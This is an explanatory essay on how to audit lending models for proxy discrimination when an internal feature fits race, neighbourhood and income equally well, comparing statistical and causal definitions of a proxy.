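# Auditing proxy discrimination when a model's internal features admit several readings

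## One internal feature, three readings

The law restricts decisions based on certain characteristics, such as race and sex, which lawyers call protected attributes. Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a trait that stands in for one of these, called a proxy. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and attendance at a women's college can be a proxy for sex. The problem is older than computers, but machine learning has made it harder, because a model trained to predict who will repay a loan can end up relying on proxies that nobody chose. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, follows the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson in separating a practical problem, how to stop a model from using proxies, from a conceptual one, what makes a trait a proxy. The conceptual problem becomes acute when researchers examine a model's internal activity and find a pattern that fits the label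 "race" about as well as "neighbourhood" or "income".

### An invented lender

In this invented example, with numbers chosen to be easy to check, a lender has 1,000 applicants. Of these, 400 carry a signal, such as a name, that they belong to group B, a racial group; 400 live in district D; and 400 have low income. The three traits overlap. In this example, the signal is never wrong, so the 400 people who carry it are exactly the members of group B.

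The lender's model contains an internal feature, F, which fires when an applicant has at least two of the three traits. The lender refuses everyone for whom F fires and approves everyone else.

| Traits the applicant has | Applicants | Feature F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, district D and low income | 160 | fires | refusal |
| Group B and district D only | 80 | fires | refusal |
| Group B and low income only | 80 | fires | refusal |
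| District D and low income only | 80 | fires | refusal |
| Group B only | 80 | silent | approval |
| District D only | 80 | silent | approval |
| Low income only | 80 | silent | approval |
| None | 360 | silent | approval |

F fires for 160 + 80 + 80 + 80 = 400 people. Suppose an engineer labels it "group B". The label fits the 320 of them who belong to group B and the 520 people outside group B for whom F does not fire, which is 840 of 1,000 people, or 84%. Two colleagues prefer the labels "district D" and "low income", which also fit 840 people each, so all three labels fit equally well.

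The three labels fail on different people. "Group B" fails on the 80 poor residents of D who are not in the group, and on the 80 members of the group who have neither of the other traits. Each label fails on 160 people, and every applicant with one or two traits is someone on whom exactly one label fails. Preferring one label would require a reason to care more about some of these failures than about others, and the counts don't provide one.

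The outcomes don't show which reading is correct either. The lender approves 80 of the 400 members of group B (20%) and 520 of the 600 other applicants (86.7%). The approval rates are also 20% and 86.7% when residents of D, or applicants with low income, are compared with everyone else, so the gap for group B is not by itself strong evidence about race.

Anyone can read F's rule in full, so more data or a longer audit would add nothing to our knowledge of how it works. It is still not obvious whether F is about race. "At least two of the three traits" describes F perfectly for all 1,000 people, so F is about none of the three. But no statute protects people with at least two of three traits. A refused applicant from group B wants to know whether the refusal counts as a refusal because of race, and they can't learn that from this description.

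Real audits will involve dozens of traits instead of three, and the labels will differ in fit by a few points. The race data will also be worse, because lenders rarely observe an applicant's race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, notes that they often estimate it from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the same practice in insurance and finds that it can distort the audit. If the auditor's "race" column comes partly from addresses, "race" and "neighbourhood" will fit a feature like F similarly for reasons unrelated to the model.

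### Why removing the race column does not remove race

Training a model without any record of race, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, can still produce discrimination by proxy. Hellman describes a bank that trains its model this way. The model relies on zip code to predict repayment, and the bank ends up disproportionately excluding Black and Latino borrowers. No one at the bank intended this, and the model has no motives. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match past records. If race correlates with repayment in those records, inputs that carry information about race will improve the predictions, so the model will tend to rely on them. If the bank bans zip code, the model will rely on the next best combination of inputs. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) concludes that proxy discrimination is probably accidental more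 often than deliberate.

The correlation may be a product of prejudice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its own past admission files. The people who had selected earlier applicants were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

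In the invented case, suppose the lender removes the signal of group B from every file but leaves district and income. Of the 240 applicants who live in D and have low income, 160 (two thirds) belong to group B, compared with only 80 of the 440 who have neither trait. A model trained without the signal that refused anyone with either trait would approve 20% of group B, as before, and 60% of the rest. One that refused only people with both traits would approve 60% of group B and 86.7% of the rest. Removing the signal can therefore narrow the gap, but by how much depends on the rule the model happens to learn in training.

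The other data in a dataset do not always reliably reveal a protected attribute such as race. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other data in several standard datasets. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.98 for race in a crime dataset and 0.93 for gender in the income dataset Adult, but only 0.69 for race in the recidivism dataset Compas and 0.68 for race in the employment dataset Folktables.

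Ceccon and colleagues then tested whether models use such traces. They took the women in Adult whose training label was "high income", changed a fifth of those labels to "low income", and trained a model on the altered data without a gender column. Before the change, the rate at which the model correctly identified high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap grew to 21 points after the change, and to 55 when the researchers changed all of the women's positive labels. A model that could not tell women from men could not have learned a bias against women in this way. In Compas, where the traces of race are weaker, even changing all the labels produced no significant difference. The altered labels also had less effect in Adult when the researchers removed the columns that best predicted gender.

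### What researchers find inside a model

Whether a model has rebuilt race depends on its internals. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, and these numbers are the network's internal activity. An internal feature is a pattern in that activity that varies with the input and can affect the output. It may be a single unit, or neuron. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that single neurons often encode several unrelated concepts, so researchers more often look for a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

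Researchers use the word "feature" both for a component of the model and for the property of the input that the component picks out, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. Below, "internal feature" always means the component, and a "reading" is a description of what the component tracks, such as "race" or "income". Feature F has three readings.

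A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some attribute from the model's internal activity, leaving the model unchanged. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that simple linear classifiers are the usual choice. Probing rests on the idea that activity can carry information about an attribute as smoke carries information about fire, a comparison that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses to connect probes with philosophical theories of representation. Using only feature F, a probe for group B would classify 840 applicants correctly, and so would a probe for district D.

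An intervention goes further by changing the internal activity to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activity, and erasure removes or neutralises one. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs and replace part of the activity from one run with the corresponding part from the other, to learn what that part carries. Erasing F from the lender's model would turn all 400 refusals into approvals. That would prove that F matters a great deal, but the result would be the same whichever of the three labels the engineer had given it.

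Probes and interventions start from an attribute or direction the researcher already has in mind, but a sparse autoencoder does not. Researchers train this second network to split the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Someone who noticed the names in the 400 files that activate F would probably write "group B", while someone who had sorted the same files by address would write "district D". Researchers disagree about the extent to which better-designed tests can avoid this problem.

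### Presence, effect and content

Much confusion about proxies comes from failing to separate three questions: whether the model contains information about race, whether that information affects the decision, and whether an internal feature is *about* race, which is a question of content.

Presence is easy to establish for feature F, since learning that it fired for an applicant raises the probability that she belongs to group B from 40% to 80%. Effect is also easy to establish, since changing the signal of group B while leaving district and income alone would flip the decision for the 320 people who have exactly one of the other two traits. But both calculations give identical figures for district and for income, so establishing presence and effect does not help the auditor determine the feature's content.

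A model can also carry information about a protected attribute without using it in the decision. If it both scores applicants and drafts letters to them, it may need to track sex to choose between "Mr" and "Ms", even if the score never draws on it. Knowing that an input affects a decision doesn't establish what the input measures. Credit scores differ between demographic groups and influence lending, yet according to Sharma practitioners have agreed that using them does not amount to treating people differently by race. Right or wrong, that agreement rests on a judgement about what a credit score measures, which no correlation could have supplied.

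The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for internal representation that match these questions fairly well. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises them, the activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the activity must in principle be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion bears on content, since a feature that is about race should be able to misrepresent someone's race. If F is about group B, it is wrong about 160 people, but if it is about having at least two of the three traits, it is never wrong. We have to choose a reading before we can count the errors, so we cannot use the errors to choose the reading. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

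A study of actual language models shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had models set interest rates for loan applicants, first with the applicant's race stated and then with only the name of a university as a hint. The hint activated the same layers of the network as the explicit statement, and the paper concludes that proxy inputs steer the model's reasoning about borrower risk. This is decent evidence that the hint reaches the parts of the model that process race, but weaker evidence about what the model represents there, because a single layer holds many features and the hint and the explicit statement could be activating different ones. The hint is also ambiguous. One of the universities was Brigham Young, a Mormon institution in Utah, whose name carries information about religion and region as well as race.

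### Why the label might matter

Anti-discrimination law has two main categories, which seem to require different things from an auditor. Disparate treatment, which British and European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Rejecting a job candidate for being a woman is a clear example, and such treatment is very hard to justify legally.

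Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Britain and Europe, occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the burden. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes disparate impact in lending as policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

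For a claim of disparate impact, the lender's approval rates of 20% and 86.7% provide most of the evidence, and the next question is whether the lender can justify its rule. What F represents hardly matters. A claim of disparate treatment seems to require that F be race, or at least a proxy for it. This difference now matters a good deal in American consumer credit, because the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, no longer recognises disparate impact after an amendment of April 2026. Civil rights groups are challenging the amendment in court.

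There are four accounts of what would make F a proxy for race. On a statistical account, it depends on correlations among F, race and the outcome that the model predicts. On a causal account, it depends on the paths by which race influences F and F influences the decision. On a third account, race can't be separated from its supposed proxies, because it is a social category partly made up of things like living in a certain district or having a low income. On a representational account, F is a proxy for race if it represents race.

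People who accept the same account can still disagree about whether tests on a model can ever single out one reading, and about whether legal liability depends on which reading is correct. The first question is about what statisticians call identifiability, which means that, under stated assumptions, the evidence fits only one explanation. On the second, Hellman suspects that the descriptive question has no single answer, and that people who ask whether a trait is a proxy really want to know whether the law should treat it as if it were the protected attribute. If she is right, an auditor could know everything about F and still need a theory of what is wrong with discrimination.

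## Proxies defined by statistics

An auditor who defines proxies statistically doesn't have to choose among the three labels for F. The law protects members of group B, not residents of district D, so the auditor could ignore district and income and measure how closely F tracks group B and how much F matters to the decision. Two auditors with the same model and data would get the same numbers without needing an opinion about what the model represents, and a regulator could announce upper limits for those numbers in advance. Showing that F also tracks poverty would be no defence, just as a postcode that tracks house prices can still track race.

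### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) worked this idea out in detail in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. They treat a model as a program and split it in two. The first part computes an intermediate result from the applicant's data, and the second computes the decision from that result and the data. The program uses a proxy for race if it can be split so that the intermediate result both tracks race and influences the decision. F is an intermediate result of this kind.

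They look inside the program because the decisions alone can mislead. In one example, a bank sorts applicants by zip code to avoid lending to Black people. To hide this, it approves interested applicants from white zip codes and uninterested ones from Black zip codes, who will probably turn the loan down. If half of each group is interested, the approval rates are equal. But the program still contains a step that sorts zip codes by race, and that step changes who gets a loan.

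To measure association, Datta and colleagues use entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. For an intermediate result X and a protected attribute Z, the association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Prediction has to work in both directions. With enough inputs, a model's data as a whole will nearly always predict race, so a one-way test would condemn most models that learn from data. If only the last digit of a zip code tracks race, the proxy is the digit and not the whole code.

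Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the auditor replaces one applicant's intermediate result with another randomly chosen applicant's and changes nothing else.

For F, the two conditional entropies are 0.629 bits each and the joint entropy is 1.600 bits, which gives an association of 0.21 with group B. F's influence is 0.48, because the decision follows F and two random applicants differ on F 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The signal of group B, which the lender's model takes as an input, has an association of 1 but an influence of only 0.16. It affects the decision only for the 320 people who have exactly one of the other two traits, and a random replacement differs from the original value for half of them on average. Whether either feature counts as a proxy depends on thresholds the auditor has to choose, and the choice can have odd results. With both thresholds at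 0.2, the auditor would flag F but miss the signal of group B itself.

The verdict can also depend on how someone has written the program, and Datta and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid. They list four conditions that a definition of proxy use ought to meet:

- If race is an input that affects the output, the model uses race.
- Replacing an input with a computation that always gives the same value does not end the use.
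- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of race does not use race.

No definition that considers only how outputs depend on inputs can meet all four conditions. A model that refuses anyone whose recorded race differs from the race their zip code suggests clearly uses race. If zip code predicts race perfectly and an engineer replaces the recorded race with that prediction, the two values never differ, so the model approves everyone. Under the condition on replacement, the model still uses race, even though it behaves exactly like a model that ignores all its inputs. Datta and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the text of the program. As a result, two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts.

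Their detection algorithm checks each of the program's sub-expressions and returns those that exceed both thresholds. To repair one, a second algorithm tries replacing expressions in or around it with constants. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold.

Datta and colleagues tried this on decision trees. They trained one on the Adult data without the gender column, and its root test used "relationship", a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair replaced a deeper test, on education, with a constant and left the root test in place. This reduced both the influence of the relationship test and the whole tree's association with gender.

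Another tree was the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, but its parts for lieutenants and captains scored 0.051 and 0.060. Everyone who passed the lieutenant exam was white, but failing it did not reliably indicate a candidate's race. In a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, a tree trained without gender had an association with gender of 0.005 as a whole and 0.020 at its root, which tested whether the applicant was jobless. These differences are tiny and the samples are small, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about firefighters or Japanese lenders.

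Datta and colleagues refer each flagged part of a program to what they call a normative judgment oracle, a person or body that decides whether the use is acceptable, because they don't equate a high score with discrimination. They note that American law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the correlation is strong, because people choose their hairstyle. A business may also be able to justify using a real proxy, as a lender might justify asking whether an applicant has a job. Correlation can't settle either point, but measuring it locates the step in the program that the oracle has to assess.

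The auditor needs the program's text and a record of each person's protected attribute. The method can miss many weak proxies that are strong in combination, and a designer could deliberately evade it. No one has run it on a deep neural network, which Datta and colleagues say would be prohibitively large as a program. Applying their definition to F assumes that another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, has already found the right parts.

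### Thresholds for regulators and lenders

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed in 2026 that lawmakers limit how much a model's decisions reveal about race, without searching for parts at all. Swisher considers whether a decision-maker "used" race to be the wrong question. The proposed measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another:

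I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of race x and decision y. In Swisher's example, a hiring tool recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits out of a possible 1. As an illustration, Swisher suggests a ceiling of 0.1 bits, or 10% of the entropy of the protected attribute. Above the ceiling, the law would presume discrimination and the company would have to justify its model. A plaintiff would not need to identify which of a hundred inputs was responsible.

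The lender's decision always follows F, so one calculation covers both the decision and F. The 320 members of group B for whom F fires contribute 0.32 × log₂(0.32/0.16) = 0.320 bits. The 520 applicants outside group B for whom F does not fire contribute 0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.36) = 0.276 bits. The two mismatched sets of 80 people contribute −0.127 bits each. The total is 0.342 bits out of a possible 0.971, or 35%, well above the ceiling. District D and low income have the same counts, so their totals are the same.

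With a yes-or-no decision, mutual information depends only on the groups' approval rates and sizes, so it measures disparate impact in different units. The bank that disguised its sorting by zip code would score zero. Swisher compares the ceiling to the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The illustrative ceiling is much more lenient. A tool that recommended 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, from pools of equal size, would fail the four-fifths rule but score only 0.03 bits. A lower ceiling would fix the leniency, but the score would still not show whether anything was serving as a proxy for race.

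In a framework for lenders published in November 2026, Sharma raises a different objection, that mutual information is an average and can therefore hide a rare but very revealing value. (Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.) In one of Sharma's simulations, about 92% of the people with a rare value belonged to the group, yet the mutual information was only 0.014. In the Adult data, the native country "United States" had higher mutual information with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did.

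Sharma's test therefore uses the feature's most revealing value. A feature has too much "proxy capacity", a term from legal scholarship, if the protected group's share of the people with at least one value, or range of values, reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the group's size because Sharma fixes the factor by which the odds of membership must rise, known as a Bayes factor. A flat threshold of 95% would require the odds to rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half the applicants, but about 614-fold for one that makes up 3%.

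Sharma tests a model's inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to internal features. When F fires, the odds that an applicant belongs to group B rise from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6. Sharma's illustrations use cut-offs of 3 and 19, so F is a proxy under the first but not the second. Lenders would choose the cut-off, and Sharma suggests they use the results for features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points, although this would mean judging current practice by a standard based on that same practice.

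The framework also gives lenders an alternative to dropping a flagged feature. A second model, trained with data on race, computes a correction for each applicant from their other features. In Californian census data, low education was a proxy for the category "some other race". One version of the correction cut that group's highest share from 29% to 16%, against a base rate of about 12%, and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that would have been lost by dropping the feature.

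But features that pass individually can still reveal race together, as Sharma acknowledges. In the invented case, living in D and having a low income each raise the odds of belonging to group B by a factor of 2.25, so both traits pass at a cut-off of 3. An applicant with both has odds three times the base rate, so the combination fails.

### Why the trait predicts the outcome

A feature can be strongly associated with a protected attribute without being a proxy for it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. A model that uses the result to predict sickle-cell anaemia satisfies any reasonable threshold for association and influence. But it would be odd to say that the test stands in for race, since it predicts the disease by detecting its cause.

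Prince and Schwarcz's definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) excludes this case. They count a neutral trait that burdens a protected group as a proxy only if that burden is, "at least in part", what makes the trait useful to the decision-maker. The decision-maker may intend this, as in redlining, where American lenders and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, often to avoid Black customers. It can also happen without anyone's knowledge, if the protected attribute itself predicts the outcome and the model has no more direct way to capture what that attribute predicts.

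Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a certain Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is why membership predicts claims. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting anything, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Membership also correlates with race, but adding race to the model would leave membership's predictive power intact, assuming that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is probably not a proxy for race.

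A trait can thus correlate with two protected attributes and be a proxy for only one. We could not draw this kind of distinction from the counts for F. To apply the test to F, we need to know who defaults. In one hypothetical case, members of group B default at a rate of 15% and everyone else at 5%, whether or not F fires. In another, people for whom F fires default at 15% and everyone else at 5%, whatever their group.

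| Applicants | Number | Defaults if group B sets the rate | Defaults if F sets the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, F fires | 320 | 48 (15%) | 48 (15%) |
| Group B, F silent | 80 | 12 (15%) | 4 (5%) |
| Others, F fires | 80 | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) |
| Others, F silent | 520 | 26 (5%) | 26 (5%) |

F predicts default either way. If the default rate depends only on membership in group B, 13% of the people for whom F fires default, compared with 6.3% of the rest. But F makes no difference to the rate within group B or among the other applicants. It predicts default only because it picks out members of group B, so it is a proxy. If the rate depends only on F, it is 15% when F fires and 5% when it doesn't, in both groups, so F is not a proxy for group B.

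The test also distinguishes between the labels. If the default rate depends on group B, F still predicts default after the auditor controls for district. Among residents of D, for example, the default rate is 12.5% when F fires and 5% when it doesn't. In that case, F is a proxy for group B, not for district D or low income.

However, a fact about borrowers breaks the tie. The model has the same rule and refuses the same 400 people in both cases, and an engineer could inspect every part of it without learning whether F was a proxy. This seems wrong if we think proxy discrimination is something a model does. A defender of Prince and Schwarcz can reply that training tends to give a model whatever features predict the outcome, so the reason F predicts default also helps explain why the model contains F. That is a good reply for the population the lender trained the model on. But if the lender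 uses the model in another city with different patterns of default, the reason F predicts default there may have nothing to do with why the model contains it.

The evidence needed for this test is also scarce, because the two sets of default rates differ only for the 160 people on whom the label "group B" fails. If F fired for exactly the members of group B, no data on defaults could distinguish the two cases. Tschantz describes a similar problem with regression, the usual way to control for a trait. When two traits predict an outcome equally well, some methods divide the weight between them, and the auditor will conclude that whichever trait they started with is a proxy for the other. The lender also refuses everyone for whom F fires, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. The auditor would need loan records from before the model was used.

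### How the definitions differ

Tschantz classifies definitions of a proxy by the relationships they require. A trait has capacity if it can predict the protected attribute, and the model uses the trait if the trait affects the decision. The decision has a bottom-line impact if it correlates with the attribute. In capacity-induced use, the trait affects the decision because it can predict the attribute. Tschantz applies this scheme to the definitions from Datta and colleagues and from Prince and Schwarcz, and the two proposals from 2026 also fit into it easily.

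| Definition | What it requires | Result for F and group B |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Capacity and use | Association 0.21, influence 0.48; depends on the thresholds |
| Swisher | Bottom-line impact | 35%, above the illustrative ceiling of 10% |
| Sharma | Capacity | Factor of 6; a proxy at a cut-off of 3 but not at 19 |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Capacity-induced use | A proxy if group B sets the default rate, but not if F does |

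Only the definition by Prince and Schwarcz can give different results for "group B", "district D" and "low income".

Tschantz does not think that any of these relationships, or any combination of them, clearly defines a proxy. The more of them hold, and the more strongly, the better the word fits. Even capacity is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a trait that correlates with a protected attribute in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia as a whole or in the world. If a company marketed a hiring tool that uses this trait worldwide, but most of its customers were in Atlanta, two auditors would need to agree on which population to count before they could agree on whether the tool relies on a proxy. Tschantz also warns that a precise definition will either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification.

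### The redlining counterexample

Hellman argues that Prince and Schwarcz's definition is too narrow because it misses unintentional redlining. In her example, a bank's model relies on zip code, which would still predict repayment if the bank controlled for race, since zip code also correlates with wealth and income. Zip code would therefore not be a proxy for race under their definition, though many people would consider it an obvious one.

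A defender of Prince and Schwarcz's definition can reply that Hellman makes it stricter than it is. She takes it to mean that a proxy predicts the outcome *only* because of its correlation with the protected attribute, but they wrote "at least in part". Suppose that everyone starts with a default rate of 5%, and that belonging to group B and having F fire each add 5 percentage points. The gap in default rates between people for whom F fires and everyone else is then 8.3 points, and it shrinks to 5 when the auditor controls for group B, so about 40% of F's predictive power comes from group B. F is therefore a proxy under the "at least in part" definition but not under the "only" version, and the same could be true of zip code.

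This reply saves the example but creates another problem. Wherever race predicts repayment, most traits that correlate with race will lose a little of their predictive power once the auditor controls for race. Nearly all of them would then be partial proxies, and a regulator would need another threshold for how much predictive power a trait must lose to count. Prince and Schwarcz don't give one. The Facebook example doesn't need one, because the predictive power either disappears or stays the same.

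The defender could instead accept that zip code is not a proxy in Hellman's case. If zip code predicts repayment because it tracks wealth, the bank is screening for wealth, and the harm to Black and Latino borrowers is an ordinary disparate impact that the bank should have to justify. Prince and Schwarcz draw their distinction partly to keep such cases separate from proxy discrimination. This answer is harder to accept now that the federal rule on consumer credit no longer recognises disparate impact, because a borrower may have no claim unless using zip code counts as using race.

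Hellman treats redlining as a closer case than a model that marks down graduates of a women's college. She finds it plausible that the law should treat zip code as if it were race, because people associate the history of lenders excluding whole areas with race. An auditor cannot find that history in current default rates, however carefully they control for race.

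## Proxies defined by causal paths

Causal definitions of a proxy can take history into account because they start from a diagram of what influences what. For redlining, the diagram would show that segregation influenced where Black families lived, and that lenders refused applicants because of where they lived. On a causal account, a feature F is a proxy for race if race influences F, F influences the decision, and that route from race to the decision is objectionable. An auditor can run the model to find out whether F influences the decision. Whether race influences F depends partly on facts about society, and whether the route is objectionable is a value judgment.

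### Changing one input

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the lender's case, arrows run from the group-B signal, district and income to F, and from F to the decision. Each variable also has a structural equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and background factors outside the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that the missing arrows encode the assumptions. Including an arrow from race to district allows for a direct influence that may be zero, but omitting it assumes there is none.

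The operation do(X = x) sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It deletes every arrow into X in the graph and replaces the equation for X with the constant x. Conditioning on X = x instead means looking only at people who already have that value.

The difference matters for F. The lender refuses 80% of applicants with the group-B signal and 13.3% of those without it, a gap of 66.7 percentage points. But applicants with the signal are also more likely to live in D and to have low incomes. If the auditor gives everyone the signal and leaves district and income alone, F fires for the 560 people who live in D, have a low income, or both. If the auditor removes the signal from everyone, F fires only for the 240 who live in D and have a low income. The refusal rate is therefore 56% with the signal and 24% without it, a gap of 32 points.

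This calculation needs no theory of society because, as Tschantz notes, anyone with access to a model can set all its inputs and run it. As before, the decision changes for the 320 people with exactly one of the other two traits, and the count is the same for district and for income. The lender would approve the 160 who have the signal if they lacked it, and would refuse the 160 who lack it if they had it.

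The auditor can therefore determine, for each applicant, whether the decision would have been different but for a given trait, which lawyers call the but-for question. For example, the lender refused a woman from group B who lives in D and has a good income. It would have approved her without the signal, and it would also have approved her if she had lived elsewhere, so both traits are but-for causes of her refusal. For the 160 people with all three traits, no single trait is a but-for cause, because any two are enough for a refusal. Even after the auditor answers the question for all 1,000 applicants and all three traits, F still has three readings.

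### Changing a person's race

Altering the signal changes what the model receives, but it doesn't change anyone's race. If the woman had belonged to another group, she might also have grown up in a different district and earned a different income. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take those further changes into account. They call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with protected attribute a and other traits x,

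P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this same person would receive if an intervention set the attribute to a′. The calculation has three steps. The auditor infers the person's background factors from what is known about her, sets her race to the other value, and then recomputes everything that race influences while holding the background factors fixed.

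In one of their examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without looking at race will overcharge members of this group. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes this unfairness, because colour and race together reveal how aggressive a driver is.

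A model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that race does not influence, directly or indirectly. But there may be few or no such variables. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, and they believed that race and sex influenced both entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They therefore postulated a hidden variable, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex. They estimated it for each student and based their predictions on it. The prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 when they used all the data. Another version, with stronger assumptions about the equations, had an error of 0.918.

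To apply this definition to F, an auditor needs information beyond the model and the 1,000 files: how race influences district and income, and what each applicant's district and income would have been if the applicant had belonged to another racial group. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to vary race on its own. Kusner and colleagues regard such an intervention as shorthand for many more specific ones, which may be impossible to carry out together.

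Counterfactual fairness can also hide discrimination, because it concerns only the total effect of the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up where women perform one unit better than men on average, and salaries depend on performance. But the executive who sets salaries has a subconscious bias and adds one unit for men. The two effects cancel out, so each employee would earn the same if their sex had been different. The salaries are counterfactually fair, even though the executive pays men more than women for the same performance.

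### Deciding which paths are acceptable

To detect the executive's bias, an auditor has to examine each path from sex to salary separately. The usual example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider a direct path from sex to admission unfair, but not the path through choice of department.

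Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along unacceptable paths. They start from a 1996 decision by an American appeals court, which asked whether an employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". They translate this into what statisticians call the natural direct effect:

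E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

Here E is an average, Y is the decision, and M is a mediator, a variable such as choice of department that lies on a path between the attribute and the decision. Y(a, M(a′)) is the decision if the attribute were a but the mediator had the value it would have had under a′. The same method works for any path. The auditor sets the attribute to a along the path in question and to a′ along every other path. For a hiring decision that depends on number of children, M, and a strength test, W, the effect of gender through the test alone is

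E[Y(a′, M(a′), W(a, M(a′)))] − E[Y(a′)]

Nabi and Shpitser think it would be wrong for gender to affect hiring through the number of children. They accept a path through a strength test for a construction job but not for an accounting job. The causal graph could be the same for both jobs, so the difference must come from someone's view of what each job requires.

The auditor must also have measured the right variables. If an unrecorded factor influences both a mediator and the decision, the data may not determine the effect along a path. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes computable, because the result would apply to a causal model the auditor doesn't believe. They suggest measuring the missing factor or calculating bounds on the effect.

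After choosing the unacceptable paths, an engineer can try to remove their effect. Nabi and Shpitser did this when training a model to predict reoffending from the Compas data. They accepted the path from race through prior convictions but not the direct one. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. They restricted this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

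Chiappa and Gillam correct each person's data instead. In a linear model, they subtract the part of a trait that the protected attribute contributes along an unfair path and keep the rest, including whatever is specific to the individual. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) applies such a correction to a rejected female applicant. The correction changes the direct contribution of sex to the decision. It also changes her department variable, but only if the path from sex to department is unfair, and she can then get a different prediction. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair.

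Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, have the analyst label variables instead of whole paths. They describe two attitudes. A sceptic objects to every path from race to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that race influences in a way the analyst accepts. If an unblocked path remains, the decision shows unresolved discrimination. Someone with a more benevolent view accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy. A model R then avoids proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

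P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

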